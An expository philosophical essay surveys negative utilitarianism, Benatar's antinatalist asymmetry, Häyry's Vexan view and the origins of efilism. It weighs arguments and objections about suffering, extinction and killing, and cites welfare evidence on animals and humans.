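The proof starts by showing that a single tortured life is worse than any number of dreary ones. If one tortured life were no worse than some number of dreary lives, say a thousand, then two tortured lives would be no worse than two thousand dreary ones, three would be no worse than three thousand, and so on. For any number of tortured lives, some number of dreary lives would be at least as bad, which contradicts the first premise.

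However many blissful lives we add to the world, the second premise implies that also adding enough dreary lives, say a million, makes the world worse than if we had added nobody. One tortured life is worse than a million dreary ones, so replacing the dreary lives with one tortured life makes the world worse still. Therefore, no number of blissful lives can make up for one tortured life.

The future will almost certainly contain at least one terrible life, so the threshold view seems to imply that it would be better if nobody else ever came to exist. Mogensen considers this the view's greatest drawback, but he offers two reasons why it is less serious than it is for strong negative utilitarianism. First, a defender could set the threshold at suffering so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever live such a life. Second, the view is only about which populations are better, so someone can combine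 it with a rule against killing.

Some philosophers think the threshold is plausible in its own right and appeal to stories like Ursula Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a city's happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. Many readers sympathise with the citizens who leave. Mogensen doubts that this reaction has much to do with the threshold. Leaving does nothing for the child, so it makes more sense as a refusal to take part in wronging her. He then imagines that the child lives in a distant country and suffers for reasons unconnected with the city, but can be helped only if someone destroys the city's happiness. In that case, he no longer feels that the happiness must be given up.

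Anyone who rejects the threshold has to give up one of the assumptions. The obvious way to reject the first premise is to accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, which some economists say they don't find repugnant. Someone could instead say that tortured lives and very large numbers of dreary ones can't always be ranked against each other. But if Mogensen's other assumptions hold, this leads to another disturbing result. If enough tortured lives lay ahead, it would not be worse for all sentient life to vanish instantly, no matter how many blissful lives also lay ahead.

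Rejecting the second premise means accepting that some lives are so good that they justify adding any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living. One theory with this result scores every life twice, once for deep matters such as autonomy and meaning and once for minor pleasures and pains. It compares populations by their total score on deep matters and uses the second total only to break ties. A life just short of worth living scores 0 on deep matters, so no number of them can cancel out one rich life. Enough rich lives can also outweigh a tortured one. The drawback is that a few excellent lives would be enough to justify billions of beings having lives they would be better off without.

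Giving up one of the ranking principles helps less. Mogensen can't take seriously giving up the second. Without the third, whether to have a child could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Giving up the first is more plausible, but it leaves a weaker threshold, some number of tortured lives that no amount of happiness can outweigh. Mogensen cites an estimate of ten billion billion billion future people. If the threshold were ten billion tortured lives, one in a billion billion of those people would be enough to reach it.

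### Ord's objections and the replies to them

Ord thinks every version of negative utilitarianism fails. He says he knows of no mainstream philosopher who has ever supported it, but Knutsson (2016) disputes this and lists philosophers who have held it or something close to it. Ord's arguments deserve more attention than the number of supporters, and the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* replies to each of them.

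To argue against strong negative utilitarianism, Ord imagines a utopia of love and joy without any suffering. It is about to lose almost all its happiness, leaving the inhabitants with no pleasures except muzak and potatoes, and one person can prevent this. If that person is a strong negative utilitarian, they don't care either way, because neither world contains suffering. Ord calls the theory "devastatingly callous". The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that words like "threat" and "loss" make readers imagine disappointed people, and disappointment would be suffering. It suggests imagining a choice between creating a blissful world and a perfectly untroubled one, and doubts that there would be anything wrong with choosing the second. This is a fairer test, but a strong negative utilitarian must still have no preference between the two worlds, and many people would choose the blissful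 one without hesitation.

Lexical negative utilitarians would save the utopia unless doing so meant that somebody pricked a thumb on a rose thorn. Ord supposes that the gardener who pricks a thumb thinks the smell of the rose was well worth it. The lexical view would still require reducing everyone's life to muzak and potatoes to prevent that one prick. The Center replies that the experience at the painful moment is itself a victim, and that pleasure at other moments may not make up for it. But this treats the gardener almost as a different person from one second to the next, and most people plan their lives on the assumption that they remain the same person. The Center also replies that negative utilitarians who care about preferences need not take happiness away from people who want to keep it.

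Ord objects to the threshold version, which may avoid these cases by letting people ignore pinpricks. He uses a long sequence of pains, from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each pain is only a limited number of times worse than the next one down, agony is only a limited number of times worse than a pinprick. Enough happiness can outweigh a pinprick, so some larger amount should be able to outweigh agony. Ord thinks a defender can resist this only by finding a sudden jump somewhere in the sequence, such as two nearly identical pains, one infinitely worse than the other.

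Knutsson answers that instead of calling some suffering "infinitely worse" than certain other things, one can say it is worse than any number of them. The boundary doesn't have to be sharp, since people can tell bald men from non-bald men without knowing which hair makes the difference. The Center adds that Ord assumes numbers can represent all value and can be added up, which believers in a threshold deny. These replies show that the threshold is coherent, but it remains almost as odd that, somewhere in the sequence, happiness can no longer outweigh suffering.

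Knutsson also suggests that the value of happiness might have a ceiling. If all the happiness in the world could never be worth more than 1 million units, it could outweigh suffering worth 500,000 units but not suffering worth 2 million. This view needs no jump, but it makes the length of the future matter a great deal. If suffering has no ceiling and every century adds 100,000 units of it, after more than ten centuries no amount of happiness could outweigh the total. Someone who held this view could think that a short human history was good and a long one was bad, even if everyday life was the same in both.

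Ord objects that the weighted version may be meaningless. Saying that suffering counts ten times as much as happiness requires a common unit for both, and there is no natural one. If the unit is moral importance, one unit of suffering matters exactly as much as one unit of happiness by definition. If it is contribution to a person's well-being, the theory faces a further objection. The Center proposes felt intensity as the unit, and points out that classical utilitarians also need a common scale, since they say suffering and happiness count equally. The problem therefore isn't unique to the weighted version, but a figure like 5.13 is meaningless until someone says how to compare a unit of joy with a unit of pain.

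Ord's main objection is that negative utilitarianism can make things worse for everyone. People often accept some suffering for the sake of happiness, as when they run for a bus to get to the theatre on time. Suppose everyone in a group wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness, both measured by their effect on well-being. Someone who gives suffering ten times the moral weight of happiness must call the trade wrong, even though it would benefit all of them.

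Knutsson doubts that running for a bus involves suffering at all. If it does, the runner may be avoiding worse feelings, such as regret at missing the first act. The Center also notes that Epicureans and many Buddhists would deny that pure pleasure can compensate for suffering. It then raises the reverse objection, that classical utilitarianism would in theory require people to accept intense suffering for a pleasure that classical utilitarians consider worth it, even if they strongly preferred not to.

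Weighted negative utilitarians can best reply by putting the extra weight on suffering inside well-being itself. If intense suffering harms a person more than equally intense happiness benefits them, then a trade that is good for everyone is also good according to the theory. But then they disagree with classical utilitarians mainly about how bad suffering is for the person who has it. Strong negative utilitarians can't use this reply unless they hold that happiness contributes nothing to well-being, which Ord considers a crazy view of what is good for someone.

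Finally, Ord points to some unpleasant practical implications. If human lives contain more bad than good, then other things being equal, it would be good if one's own mother died, and the best healthcare system would save as few lives as possible. The Center replies that other things are generally not equal, because the good a life does for others will often far outweigh the suffering in it, and a murder victim may suffer more than they would have by living on. It also points out that classical utilitarians face the same problem with anyone whose future holds more suffering than happiness. These are good replies about individual deaths, but they are weaker as objections to ending all life at once, because nobody would be left who needed help.

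The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, concedes that common objections to the theory have counterparts against classical utilitarianism, and so have "little force" in a comparison of the two. He therefore looks for new cases that count only against the negative version. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which quotes his concession in its *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, argues that there are worse cases against classical utilitarianism.

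### Does the world contain more suffering than happiness?

A strong negative utilitarian doesn't need to know whether there is more suffering than happiness, because on their view even a small amount of suffering makes an inhabited world worse than an empty one. A classical utilitarian would prefer an empty future only if suffering exceeded happiness in the future that would otherwise occur. Weighted negative utilitarians fall between these views because they count suffering more heavily than happiness. If they give it 10 times the weight, they would prefer an empty future only if suffering were more than a tenth as large as happiness.

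Ord thinks that the average human life has meaningfully positive well-being. The Center for Reducing Suffering objects that he is considering only a small minority of the beings who can suffer. Knutsson cites animal welfare scores from two experts, Norwood and Shields, who roughly agreed about caged laying hens (−8 and −7) but not about chickens raised for meat (3 and −8).

Chickens are numerous enough for this disagreement to decide the total. American farms raised nearly 9 billion chickens for meat in 2007 and kept 320 million laying hens, according to figures Mogensen takes from Norwood and his co-author Jayson Lusk. The meat birds lived for four to eight weeks, so roughly a billion were alive at any time. If each score measures a bird's welfare at a given moment and all the hens were in cages, Norwood's scores for the two groups add up to about +0.4 billion and Shields's to about −10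 billion.

That small positive total leaves out many animals that Norwood and Lusk also judged to be badly off, including veal calves, most pigs and the birds kept to breed meat chickens. The breeding birds get only 25–35% of the food they would like to eat. Mogensen reports a study that found around 28% of meat chickens in some pain from leg problems shortly before slaughter, but meat chickens also have plenty of food and water, and litter to scratch in.

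Expert scores like these can show that some farming systems are worse than others, and the agreement about caged hens should be taken seriously. But they can't show whether total welfare is positive or negative, because nobody has measured the point at which a chicken's life becomes more good than bad. They also don't measure how a chicken's misery compares with a person's contentment. Farming can change too, so today's scores are weak evidence that the future has to be bad.

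Wild animals are far more numerous. Mogensen cites rough estimates of 10,000 trillion ants and hundreds of trillions of bristlemouths, a small deep-sea fish. Many species have far more young than can survive. A lioness may have 20 cubs in her lifetime, but a cod may have a million or more young, and nearly all of them die before they can breed. If a short life ending in a painful death is bad overall, most lives in such species are bad.

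In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng modeled the balance of enjoyment and suffering in animals. In his model, animals evolved to feel enjoyment when they succeed and suffering when they fail, and both feelings take bodily resources to produce. Far more animals fail to reproduce than succeed. Ng concluded that, on plausible assumptions about the resources required, natural selection would produce more total suffering than enjoyment.

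In 2019, Zach Groff and Ng corrected an error in Ng's model in *Does Suffering Dominate Enjoyment in the Animal Kingdom?* The corrected model no longer supports the conclusion that suffering predominates, and leaves it unclear whether suffering or enjoyment does. They also found that a higher rate of failure could make average welfare better or worse, depending on the species.

In a simplified case, the balance between enjoyment and suffering depends on how quickly the resources needed to produce a feeling rise with its intensity. Suppose one animal succeeds for every nine that fail, and motivating them takes a gap of 10 units between how success feels and how failure feels. Suppose also that evolution favors the division between reward and punishment that uses the fewest resources overall. If resource use rises with the square of intensity, the winner gets 9 units of enjoyment and each loser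 gets 1 unit of suffering, so the totals are equal at 9 each. If it rises with the cube, the winner gets 7.5 units and each loser suffers 2.5, which makes 22.5 units of suffering against 7.5 of enjoyment. If it rises more slowly than the square, total enjoyment exceeds total suffering.

So a high death rate doesn't by itself show that suffering predominates in nature. But the correction doesn't show that wild animals are happy either, because biologists don't know the true cost curves or how many of these animals are sentient. A newly hatched fish may be conscious only faintly or not at all. Mogensen thinks many animal lives, if they are bad, may be only slightly bad. Whether trillions of such lives outweigh the best human lives depends on his second premise. Someone who rejects it can grant that most animals have lives not worth living and still think the world is good on balance.

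### Can people judge their own lives?

Humans at least can say how they are doing, and most say that they are doing reasonably well. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), Benatar argues that they are poor judges. People remember good experiences more readily than bad ones and are too optimistic about the future. They adapt to misfortune and stop noticing it. They also judge their lives by comparison with other people's, so they overlook hardships that everybody shares, such as tiredness, hunger, illness and the frustration of wanting things they don't have. (Metzinger suspects a deeper bias in favour of existing at all.)

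These tendencies are good reason to be cautious about cheerful reports, but they don't all support Benatar's conclusion. Selective memory can make a person wrong about how last year felt. But someone who adapts to losing the use of their legs and comes to enjoy life again may not be making a mistake, at least if well-being depends on how life feels. Comparison can distort in either direction, since people who compare themselves with richer neighbours may underrate a comfortable life. And people can overrate their lives without the true value being below zero, as when someone rates their life at 7 but should rate it at 6.

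Surveys of life satisfaction usually ask people to place themselves on a ladder, with the worst possible life for them at 0 and the best possible life at 10. In the *World Happiness Report* for 2025, the average was about 7.7 in Finland and 1.4 in Afghanistan, and most countries averaged above 5. These figures are good evidence that people in Finland think better of their lives than people in Afghanistan do, but an average above 5 doesn't show that happiness exceeds suffering in a country, because 5 is only the middle of the ladder. Nobody has established which rung divides a life worth living from one that isn't, and it may differ from person to person.

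Questions about recent feelings come closer to what a utilitarian wants to know. When the polling company Gallup asked adults around the world in 2024 about the previous day, about seven in ten said they had felt a lot of enjoyment, and nearly four in ten said they had felt a lot of worry. Many people must have given both answers. The survey doesn't measure how strong each feeling was or how long it lasted. It also leaves out young children and people too ill to be interviewed.

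These surveys still give a classical utilitarian some reason to think that ordinary human life is better than nonexistence. They hardly matter to someone who accepts a lexical threshold, because if no amount of happiness can make up for one tortured life, it makes no difference whether the average answer is 3 or 8. A poll of a thousand people per country could also easily miss a life that bad.

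## What do antinatalists hold, and do they support killing?

In *Every Conceivable Harm*, a 2012 reply to his critics, Benatar argues that coming into existence harms everyone, including people whose lives are nearly perfect, but he doesn't think anyone should kill them. His argument is meant to work even if people who say in surveys that they are happy are right.

In *Introduction*, which opens a journal forum, Hallich and Hauskeller (2022) describe Benatar as the leading contemporary proponent of antinatalism. They distinguish ecological antinatalists, who object to the harm each extra person does to the planet, from compassion-based antinatalists, who object to the harm that person would suffer. Benatar has used both kinds of argument, but his main concern is for the child.

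### Benatar's asymmetry

The argument compares a situation in which some person, X, exists with one in which X never exists.

| | X exists | X never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

The entries in the right-hand column are comparisons. Absent pain is "good" because it is better than the pain X would have had. Absent pleasure is "not bad" because it is no worse than the pleasure X would have had, since nobody is deprived of it. Never existing is therefore better in terms of pain and no worse in terms of pleasure, so Benatar concludes that it is better overall, however much of each the life contains.

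The philosopher David Boonin describes a Lucky Child whose life would contain 1 million units of pleasure and only 100 of pain. Most people would say that creating this child does it no harm. Benatar says that it does, because the pain is a real cost and the pleasure is no advantage over never existing. (Fehige reached a similar verdict by claiming that satisfied preferences are worth nothing. Benatar agrees that pleasure is good for people who exist.)

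Benatar illustrates the point with two people called Sick and Healthy. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly. Healthy never falls ill and would recover slowly if he did. Quick recovery is good for Sick, but it doesn't make him better off than Healthy, who has no use for it. Benatar thinks pleasure is similarly good for those who exist, but its absence is no loss to those who don't.

The most damaging objection is that Benatar changes his standard from one row of the table to the other. If absent pain is good even though nobody is there to enjoy the relief, absent pleasure should be bad even though nobody is there to miss it. If we judge both by the interests of the person who would have existed, the Lucky Child's missing pleasure is an enormous loss. If we ignore the interests of people who never exist, sparing them pain isn't a gain for anyone. Neither standard supports Benatar's table,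 in which absent pain is good but absent pleasure isn't bad.

Benatar replies that we should accept the uneven table because it best explains four other judgements that most people share:

- We have a duty not to create people who would be miserable, but no duty to create people who would be happy.
- It is strange to have a child in order to benefit that child, but not strange to decide against it because the child would suffer.
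- Parents can regret, for a suffering child's sake, that they had the child. Nobody can regret, for an uncreated child's sake, that they didn't.
- We are sad about people suffering far away, but we don't grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

He also invents "shmersons", beings who would get great pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears if they existed. He thinks it would be bizarre to say the world is worse without them.

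Boonin holds that absent pleasure is worse than the pleasure would have been, if the life would have been worth starting. He tries to explain the difference in duties by arguing that an act is wrong, other things being equal, only when it makes things worse for somebody who actually exists at some time. A couple who create a miserable child therefore wrong that child, but declining to create a happy child wrongs nobody. Benatar answers that this explains only duties. If the absence of pleasure really is worse, the couple who remain childless have something to regret, even if they did nothing wrong. He also asks why morality should focus on actual people for whom we make things worse and not on those for whom we make things better.

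He has a point about regret, but his case depends on how firmly people hold all four judgements. The judgement about duties is probably the most widely shared, and Boonin can explain it. Further-loss theorists, who think the absence of future people would be a tragedy, already reject the judgement about empty islands.

Unlike most critics, Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, grants that the asymmetry is real but denies that "better never to have been" follows from it. Painless lives show why ranking existence against never existing is puzzling. The philosopher Campbell Brown quotes Benatar as writing that a life containing only good "is neither a harm nor a benefit", so that we should be indifferent between living it and never existing. Suppose one painless life lasts a single pleasant afternoon and another lasts eighty delightful years. If each is exactly as good as never existing, they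 should be equally good, but the second is obviously better. Benatar could say that comparing two lives is different from comparing a life with no life, but he would then have to explain how the second comparison works.

Some antinatalists don't rely on the asymmetry either. Häyry and Sukenick call it "incomprehensible", and they find arguments from the poor quality of all life unconvincing. They object instead that parents can give their children's lives a nearly universal meaning only by steering them, before they are old enough to decide what they want, towards having children of their own.

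### Worth starting and worth continuing

Benatar admits that the asymmetry isn't enough by itself to establish antinatalism. It is meant to show that coming into existence is a harm, but some harms are as minor as a pinprick, and parents can sometimes justify inflicting those. He relies on his pessimism about the quality of life to show that the harm is serious. For anyone who rejects both arguments, he adds that parents are gambling with someone else's welfare. Brooke Alan Trisel, one of his critics, pointed out that 94% of children have no serious birth defect. Benatar replied that birth defects are only a few of the thousands of terrible things that can happen to people, and that nearly everyone suffers severe pain, assault, serious illness or an early death.

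Benatar thinks someone can consider life this bad and still object to ending it, because "a life worth living" can mean either a life worth starting or a life worth continuing. In his example, the prospect of lacking a limb would make a life not worth starting, but hardly anyone thinks that losing a limb makes a life not worth continuing. People who exist usually have a strong interest in continuing to exist, which only a great deal of suffering can outweigh, while someone who never exists has no interest in starting.

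He compares this to marking essays, where an examiner can judge every essay against a perfect score and still set one mark for a pass and a higher one for a first. Similarly, he can hold that only a perfect life is worth starting and still accept that a very imperfect one is worth continuing.

This is why Benatar accepts dying-extinction and rejects killing-extinction. Killing everyone would take from billions of people a life they wanted to keep, while nobody loses such a life if people stop having children. *Can human extinction be morally desirable?* (Van Niekerk, 2022) attributes to Benatar the view that the extinction of all sentient life is morally desirable. This fairly describes the outcome he prefers, but he has made clear that he means dying-extinction.

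He is more hesitant about wild animals. He told Lawrence Anton, who makes videos about antinatalism, that it would be better if these animals didn't breed, and that there may be some reason to prevent it. Stronger reasons not to interfere could outweigh that reason. He has also said that humanity's record gives no grounds for thinking people are good at reducing suffering.

### Phased extinction

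If everyone stopped having children tomorrow, the youngest people now alive would one day be old with nobody to grow their food or nurse them. Phased extinction is meant to reduce this problem by shrinking the population over many generations. Some people would still have children, but only as many as were needed to spare people already alive from something worse.

A rough calculation shows why an antinatalist could prefer a gradual decline in population to an immediate end to births. Suppose every life brings one unit of harm to the person who lives it, and growing old in a world without younger people brings three more. If all 8 billion people now alive stopped having children at once, they would suffer 24 billion extra units. If each generation were instead half the size of the one before, and this were enough to keep everyone comfortable, humanity would dwindle to its last member in about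 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. About 8 billion more people would live, and they would suffer about 8 billion units in total, a third of the extra harm from stopping at once.

But to benefit others, those 8 billion people would bear harm they would otherwise have escaped. An antinatalist who thinks it is wrong to seriously harm one person to help another would have to reject the plan and accept the miserable ending, while one who cares only about total harm would support it. The plan also depends on a thousand years of cooperation, since any generation could let the population grow again.

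### Does the asymmetry lead to promortalism?

Several philosophers think Benatar can't oppose birth without also favouring death. McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett argue in *Better no longer to be* that promortalism follows from his asymmetry together with his low opinion of life, and they credit Elizabeth Harman with reaching this conclusion earlier. They reason that death ends a person's pain, which is good, and also their pleasure, which isn't bad if nobody is left to miss it. The dead would then be in the same position as people who never existed.

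Benatar replies that absent pleasure is "not bad" only when it deprives nobody. A woman who dies at forty did exist, and most people think her death deprives her of the good years she would have had. To deny this, his critics need the Epicurean view that death can't harm the person who dies. Few people accept that view, and it isn't part of his asymmetry. He adds that if the Epicureans are right, everyone, not only antinatalists, will have to accept that killing people doesn't harm them.

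Benatar is right that the asymmetry doesn't imply promortalism by itself. But an Epicurean who isn't an antinatalist thinks death is neither good nor bad for the person who dies. Death becomes *better* than living only if we add Benatar's claim that absent pain is good even when nobody enjoys its absence, so he can't blame promortalism entirely on Epicurus. According to Benatar, his two critics disagreed about what their argument showed. One thought it reduced his view to absurdity, and the other thought his view was correct.

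Benatar's pessimism causes him more difficulty than the asymmetry does. If death is bad because it takes away a good future, it isn't bad in this way for someone whose future would be mostly bad. Benatar has written that even the best lives are very poor. If he is right, his explanation of why death is bad seems to imply that it usually isn't. Sullivan-Bissett raised this objection to his later work, concluding that death would be better for most people if he were right about the human predicament. Her argument gives no reason to believe this about death if his pessimism is mistaken.

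Benatar answers that starting a life can be a serious harm even if that life isn't bad at every point. The worst part may be decades away or already over. People who overrate their lives may still have lives worth continuing. He also thinks the wish to go on living matters even when it isn't entirely rational.

In 2022 he returned to the subject in *Misconceived*, a reply to further critics. He distinguishes three groups: people whose lives are worth continuing whatever they think of them, people whose lives are too bad for optimism to make them worth continuing, and people just below the line, whose optimism may improve their lives enough to lift them above it. This distinction shows that his position is coherent, but the position works only if he can place most people above the line, with or without the help of optimism. His descriptions of human life make this difficult, and his critics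 think they rule it out.

Benatar has also suggested that death is bad because it annihilates a person, apart from any good things it takes away. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagines a man who could become unconscious for a time, then wake up and live out the rest of his life. He would gain no extra experiences, but he might still want to do it to put off the end. If his preference makes sense, death is bad for some reason besides the loss of good experiences. But Kamm grants that it would be wiser to choose a life with slightly more good in it, even if it ended sooner. If a little extra good can outweigh the badness of annihilation, avoiding annihilation doesn't seem important enough to make up for a future as grim as the one Benatar describes.

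Christopher Belshaw (2012) tries to defend the same combination of views more directly. He thinks that coming into existence was bad for us as babies, but that most of us now enjoy worthwhile lives, so it would be bad for us to die. His account avoids the problem by giving up the pessimism. Benatar objects that it also commits Belshaw to the view that killing a baby doesn't wrong it, which is much harder to believe than anything in Benatar's own argument.

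### Häyry's second need

Benatar doesn't tie his argument to any particular moral theory, so he can treat a person's interest in continuing to live as a reason not to kill them. A strong negative utilitarian has no such reason unless the killing would add to suffering. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) tries to supply one by revising the theory. His version still gives no weight to happiness, but it recognises two independent fundamental needs, not to suffer and not to have one's autonomy overridden, and treats frustrating either as equally bad. On this view, killing someone who wants to live is bad even if it is painless and reduces suffering.

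To find out who has a duty to do what, Häyry goes through five questions:

1. Does the situation frustrate a fundamental need? Wanting a new smartphone every other year doesn't count.
2. How does the affected being direct its own life? It may be a person making plans, a group with a shared will or an animal following its instincts.
3. Does it accept the frustration? If so, nobody has a duty to do anything.
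4. If not, can it help itself? If it can, it would be wise to do so, but others needn't act. If it can't, somebody has a provisional duty to help.
5. Would helping frustrate the fundamental needs of others? If not, the duty stands. If it would, the theory gives no verdict, and the case goes to a wider ethical inquiry that considers such things as common sense and proportion.

Häyry's last question contains his rule for conflicts. An ordinary negative utilitarian would add up the frustrations and choose the option with the smallest total. Häyry doubts that anyone can do this even for suffering alone, and thinks it is clearly impossible once autonomy counts too.

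The decision to have a child requires the wider inquiry because the parents' wish to reproduce conflicts with the needs of the child they would create. Häyry thinks the parents start with the weaker case, because if they had a right to have children, someone who doesn't exist yet would have a duty to be born.

The rule for conflicts does not apply to the red button. Humankind as a whole has chosen to go on living and so accepts the suffering involved, which means that nobody has a duty to end that suffering. Anyone who disagrees has no authority over the lives of those who want to survive.

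That verdict seems too quick. Humankind can't accept suffering on behalf of people who haven't been born, and Häyry counts the needs of possible children when he discusses reproduction. If he counted them here too, the question of whether to press the button would also have to go to the wider inquiry. That inquiry would very likely forbid pressing it, but the prohibition wouldn't follow from the theory alone.

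Häyry still hopes that humankind will choose to die out. He considers this prudent rather than obligatory, because on his theory people who neglect their own interests are unwise but do no wrong. In 2024 he named his position Vexan, for Voluntarily Extinctionist Antinatalism. It is about as unthreatening as extinctionism can be. He is willing to argue and plead with people but not to coerce or manipulate them, and nothing is to happen as long as anyone objects, so one couple who want a baby can keep the species going.

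Akerma argues in *On Matti Häyry's "Exit Duty Generator"* that the second need is unnecessary. He points out that suffering has never meant only physical pain, and that overriding the wishes of people or animals makes them suffer. A cow, for example, bellows for the calf that a farmer has taken away. Akerma thinks that if nobody notices when a wish is overridden, nothing morally relevant has happened.

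Akerma accepts that, on this view, instantly killing a castaway who wanted to live would harm no one if nobody ever found out. He says that instantly ending the human race would harm no one either, and would be less reprehensible than a single murder in a robbery, because the murder leaves others to suffer. He calls this result "grotesquely counterintuitive" and says he wouldn't press the button himself, partly for fear that it wouldn't work.

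His criticism shows why Häyry wanted a second need. Akerma can explain why it is bad to override people's wishes when they notice, but if someone pressed the red button, nobody would have time to notice. Anyone who thinks the killer wronged the castaway needs something besides suffering to explain why. Häyry's theory uses autonomy to explain it, although he assumes that autonomy matters in this way and doesn't argue for it.

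### The last guinea pig

Häyry devised a thought experiment to find out how far antinatalists would go to prevent suffering. You are the last human and you are dying. Your companion is Marzipan, the last guinea pig. She is healthy and could live for some time, but without your care her life would be miserable. Before you die, you could end her life painlessly. Most of the usual complications are absent, since nobody would grieve for her or learn to take killing lightly, and she will have no young whichever you choose.

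Häyry expected Benatar to approve of sparing Marzipan the misery. Benatar, after all, thinks women are morally required to end pregnancies before the fetus becomes sentient, at around 28 to 30 weeks, though he doesn't want the law to require it. But that view is about preventing a sentient being from coming into existence, and Marzipan already exists. When Häyry interviewed him, Benatar said euthanasia would be right if she were suffering unspeakably now. He found the case harder because she would live normally for a significant period first. He also denied that the case had much to do with antinatalism.

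An owner would normally wait until a pet began to suffer and then decide. That is impossible here because the only person who could help will be dead by then. So the dispute is whether Marzipan's interest in the decent weeks or months ahead can outweigh the misery that is almost certain to follow. Benatar's principle that existing beings have an interest in continuing to exist doesn't settle this, since he accepts that suffering can outweigh that interest. He would need to say how much suffering it takes, and whether future suffering counts in full.

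Häyry's theory doesn't give a clear answer either. Marzipan has a need not to suffer, but Häyry also treats animals' survival instinct as a kind of autonomy. His rule for conflicts covers helping some beings at the expense of others, but here both needs belong to the same guinea pig. A strong negative utilitarian would find the choice easy and end her life. Akerma would do the same if he applied his reasoning about the castaway, since Marzipan would never know.

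### Views on which only humans should die out

Some extinctionists want animals to outlive us. Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, hopes that the biosphere will recover once people have died out, and that the remaining creatures will go on living, dying and evolving. Patricia MacCormack, a philosopher in the continental tradition, takes a similar view in *The Ahuman Manifesto*. She combines antinatalism with a strict veganism that rejects every human use of animals, and sees human extinction as a way to give the world back to animals.

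Knight and MacCormack both object to ending animal life as well. Knight calls the idea "more human hubris", and MacCormack doubts that people have any right to do it. MacCormack describes Benatar as an "efilist philosopher", which is wrong about his attitude to killing but does reflect a disagreement about animals. Benatar thinks a world without sentient animals would be better, while Knight and MacCormack consider a forest full of animals a good outcome, even though many of those animals will starve or be eaten alive.

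Human-only extinction would end factory farming, but it would otherwise be a poor way to minimise suffering. Vinding estimates that wild animals make up more than 99% of sentient beings on Earth. They would go on suffering, and humans, the only creatures that might one day have learned to help them, would be gone. Knight and MacCormack can reply that minimising suffering was never their aim. They want to end human domination, and on that view managing nature for its own good would be another form of it.

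But all three are prepared to prevent some animals from reproducing, without the animals' consent, to spare offspring who would suffer. MacCormack would, with great reluctance, sterilise every animal that people now exploit for meat or milk. Knight would phase out domesticated animals, including pets, because they would fare badly without us. Häyry admits that an end to breeding on farms wouldn't be voluntary for the animals, but he points out that farmers already breed them without their consent. Efilists think the same reasoning applies to wild animals, whose young mostly die soon after birth.

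## What is efilism and where did it come from?

Gary Mosher, a self-taught philosopher who makes YouTube videos under the name Inmendham, built efilism around the idea that people should not leave wild animals to go on breeding and suffering. In *¿EFILismo o abiolismo?*, an article in a Spanish-language journal of philosophical pessimism, Huertas García counts more than four thousand videos by Mosher but only about 14,500 subscribers.

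### An idea from YouTube

In the mid-2000s and early 2010s, New Atheists and assorted dissidents used YouTube to debate subjects that most people avoided. UnHerd (2023) traces the antinatalist community there to Kirk Neville, who posted a two-part defence of antinatalism under the name DerivedEnergy. Some viewers realised that they already held this view but had lacked a word for it. Others posted videos agreeing or arguing with him, and a community formed around the exchange. Efilism grew out of this community as one of the more extreme versions of antinatalism.

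Huertas García dates efilism to 2007, while other academic writing on antinatalism gives 2011. The name was in use by September 2011, when a YouTube channel called "efilist" posted a video titled "Efilist 1". Mosher may have argued for the view for some years before he named it, which would explain both dates. Torres, in Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, reports that Mosher liked the word because it "sounds a little bit like 'evil'", which is how Mosher sees people who defend existence.

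Nobody knows how many efilists there are. Torres guesses perhaps a few hundred. Reddit's efilism forum had about 10,000 members when the company closed it in 2025, according to Figliuzzi's *The fringe philosophy believed to have inspired Saturday's domestic terror attack*. Both figures could be right, because people also join forums out of curiosity or to argue. Efilism has little presence in universities, although Sukenick agrees with efilists about wild animals, a point on which she and her co-author Häyry have agreed to disagree.

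The wish to end all sentient life is older than the internet. In 1892, the French feminist and animal rights campaigner Marie Huot told an interviewer that if she ever had the means to blow up the whole universe, herself included, she would become a criminal that day. She said this 66 years before R. N. Smart imagined his world-exploder, and she wanted to destroy far more than humankind. But she made the remark in passing and called the act a crime, whereas Mosher argues that ending sentient life is a responsibility.

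### The argument

Mosher has spread his reasoning over thousands of videos and two websites, but it comes down to roughly six steps:

1. Nobody designed life. Unguided physical forces produced it, and evolution then favoured whatever got genes copied, however the creatures carrying those genes felt.
2. Life consists of consumption, reproduction, cannibalism and addiction.
3. Satisfying a need brings no real gain. It only removes a harm that the need created.
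4. Nobody agrees to be born, so every birth imposes these needs on someone without permission.
5. The worst suffering happens in nature, and wild animals can't end it themselves. Only humans understand the process well enough to stop it.
6. Humans therefore have a responsibility to bring sentient life to an end, and must not die out first and leave the animals behind.

Addiction is central to this account. Mosher thinks that hunger, lust and the wish for children all resemble an addict's craving, because they make a creature uncomfortable until it gets what it wants, and then they come back. By "cannibalism" he presumably means that living things eat other living things. He stresses that all sentient creatures come from a single DNA molecule, which would make a fox and the rabbit it eats distant relatives. On his website the list has parasitism instead of cannibalism, apparently to form an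 acronym.

To illustrate the claim about needs, suppose thirst causes a gazelle 5 units of discomfort before it reaches water. On the efilist account, drinking only brings the gazelle back to zero, where it would have been if it had never been thirsty, so the 5 units are a pure loss. If it satisfies ten such needs in a day, it has still lost 50 units. As in Fehige's argument about satisfied preferences, even a life without any frustration would be only as good as never existing.

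Mosher is lenient with people who don't live up to this. He doesn't blame addicts for their addictions, and has said that he wouldn't object to an antinatalist who had a child, or to someone who opposed harming animals but still ate them. He cares whether they understand the principle and want to follow it. This attitude is humane, but it fits badly with a view about preventing suffering, since sincere regret about eating a chicken doesn't reduce the chicken's suffering.

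### Which steps rest on evidence?

The claim about evolution is the best supported. Natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, and an animal that spends its life anxious and hungry may leave more of them than a contented one. But this shows only that selection doesn't optimise for welfare. Selection also favours pleasure when pleasure helps spread genes, and the corrected model by Groff and Ng does not settle whether enjoyment or suffering predominates among animals.

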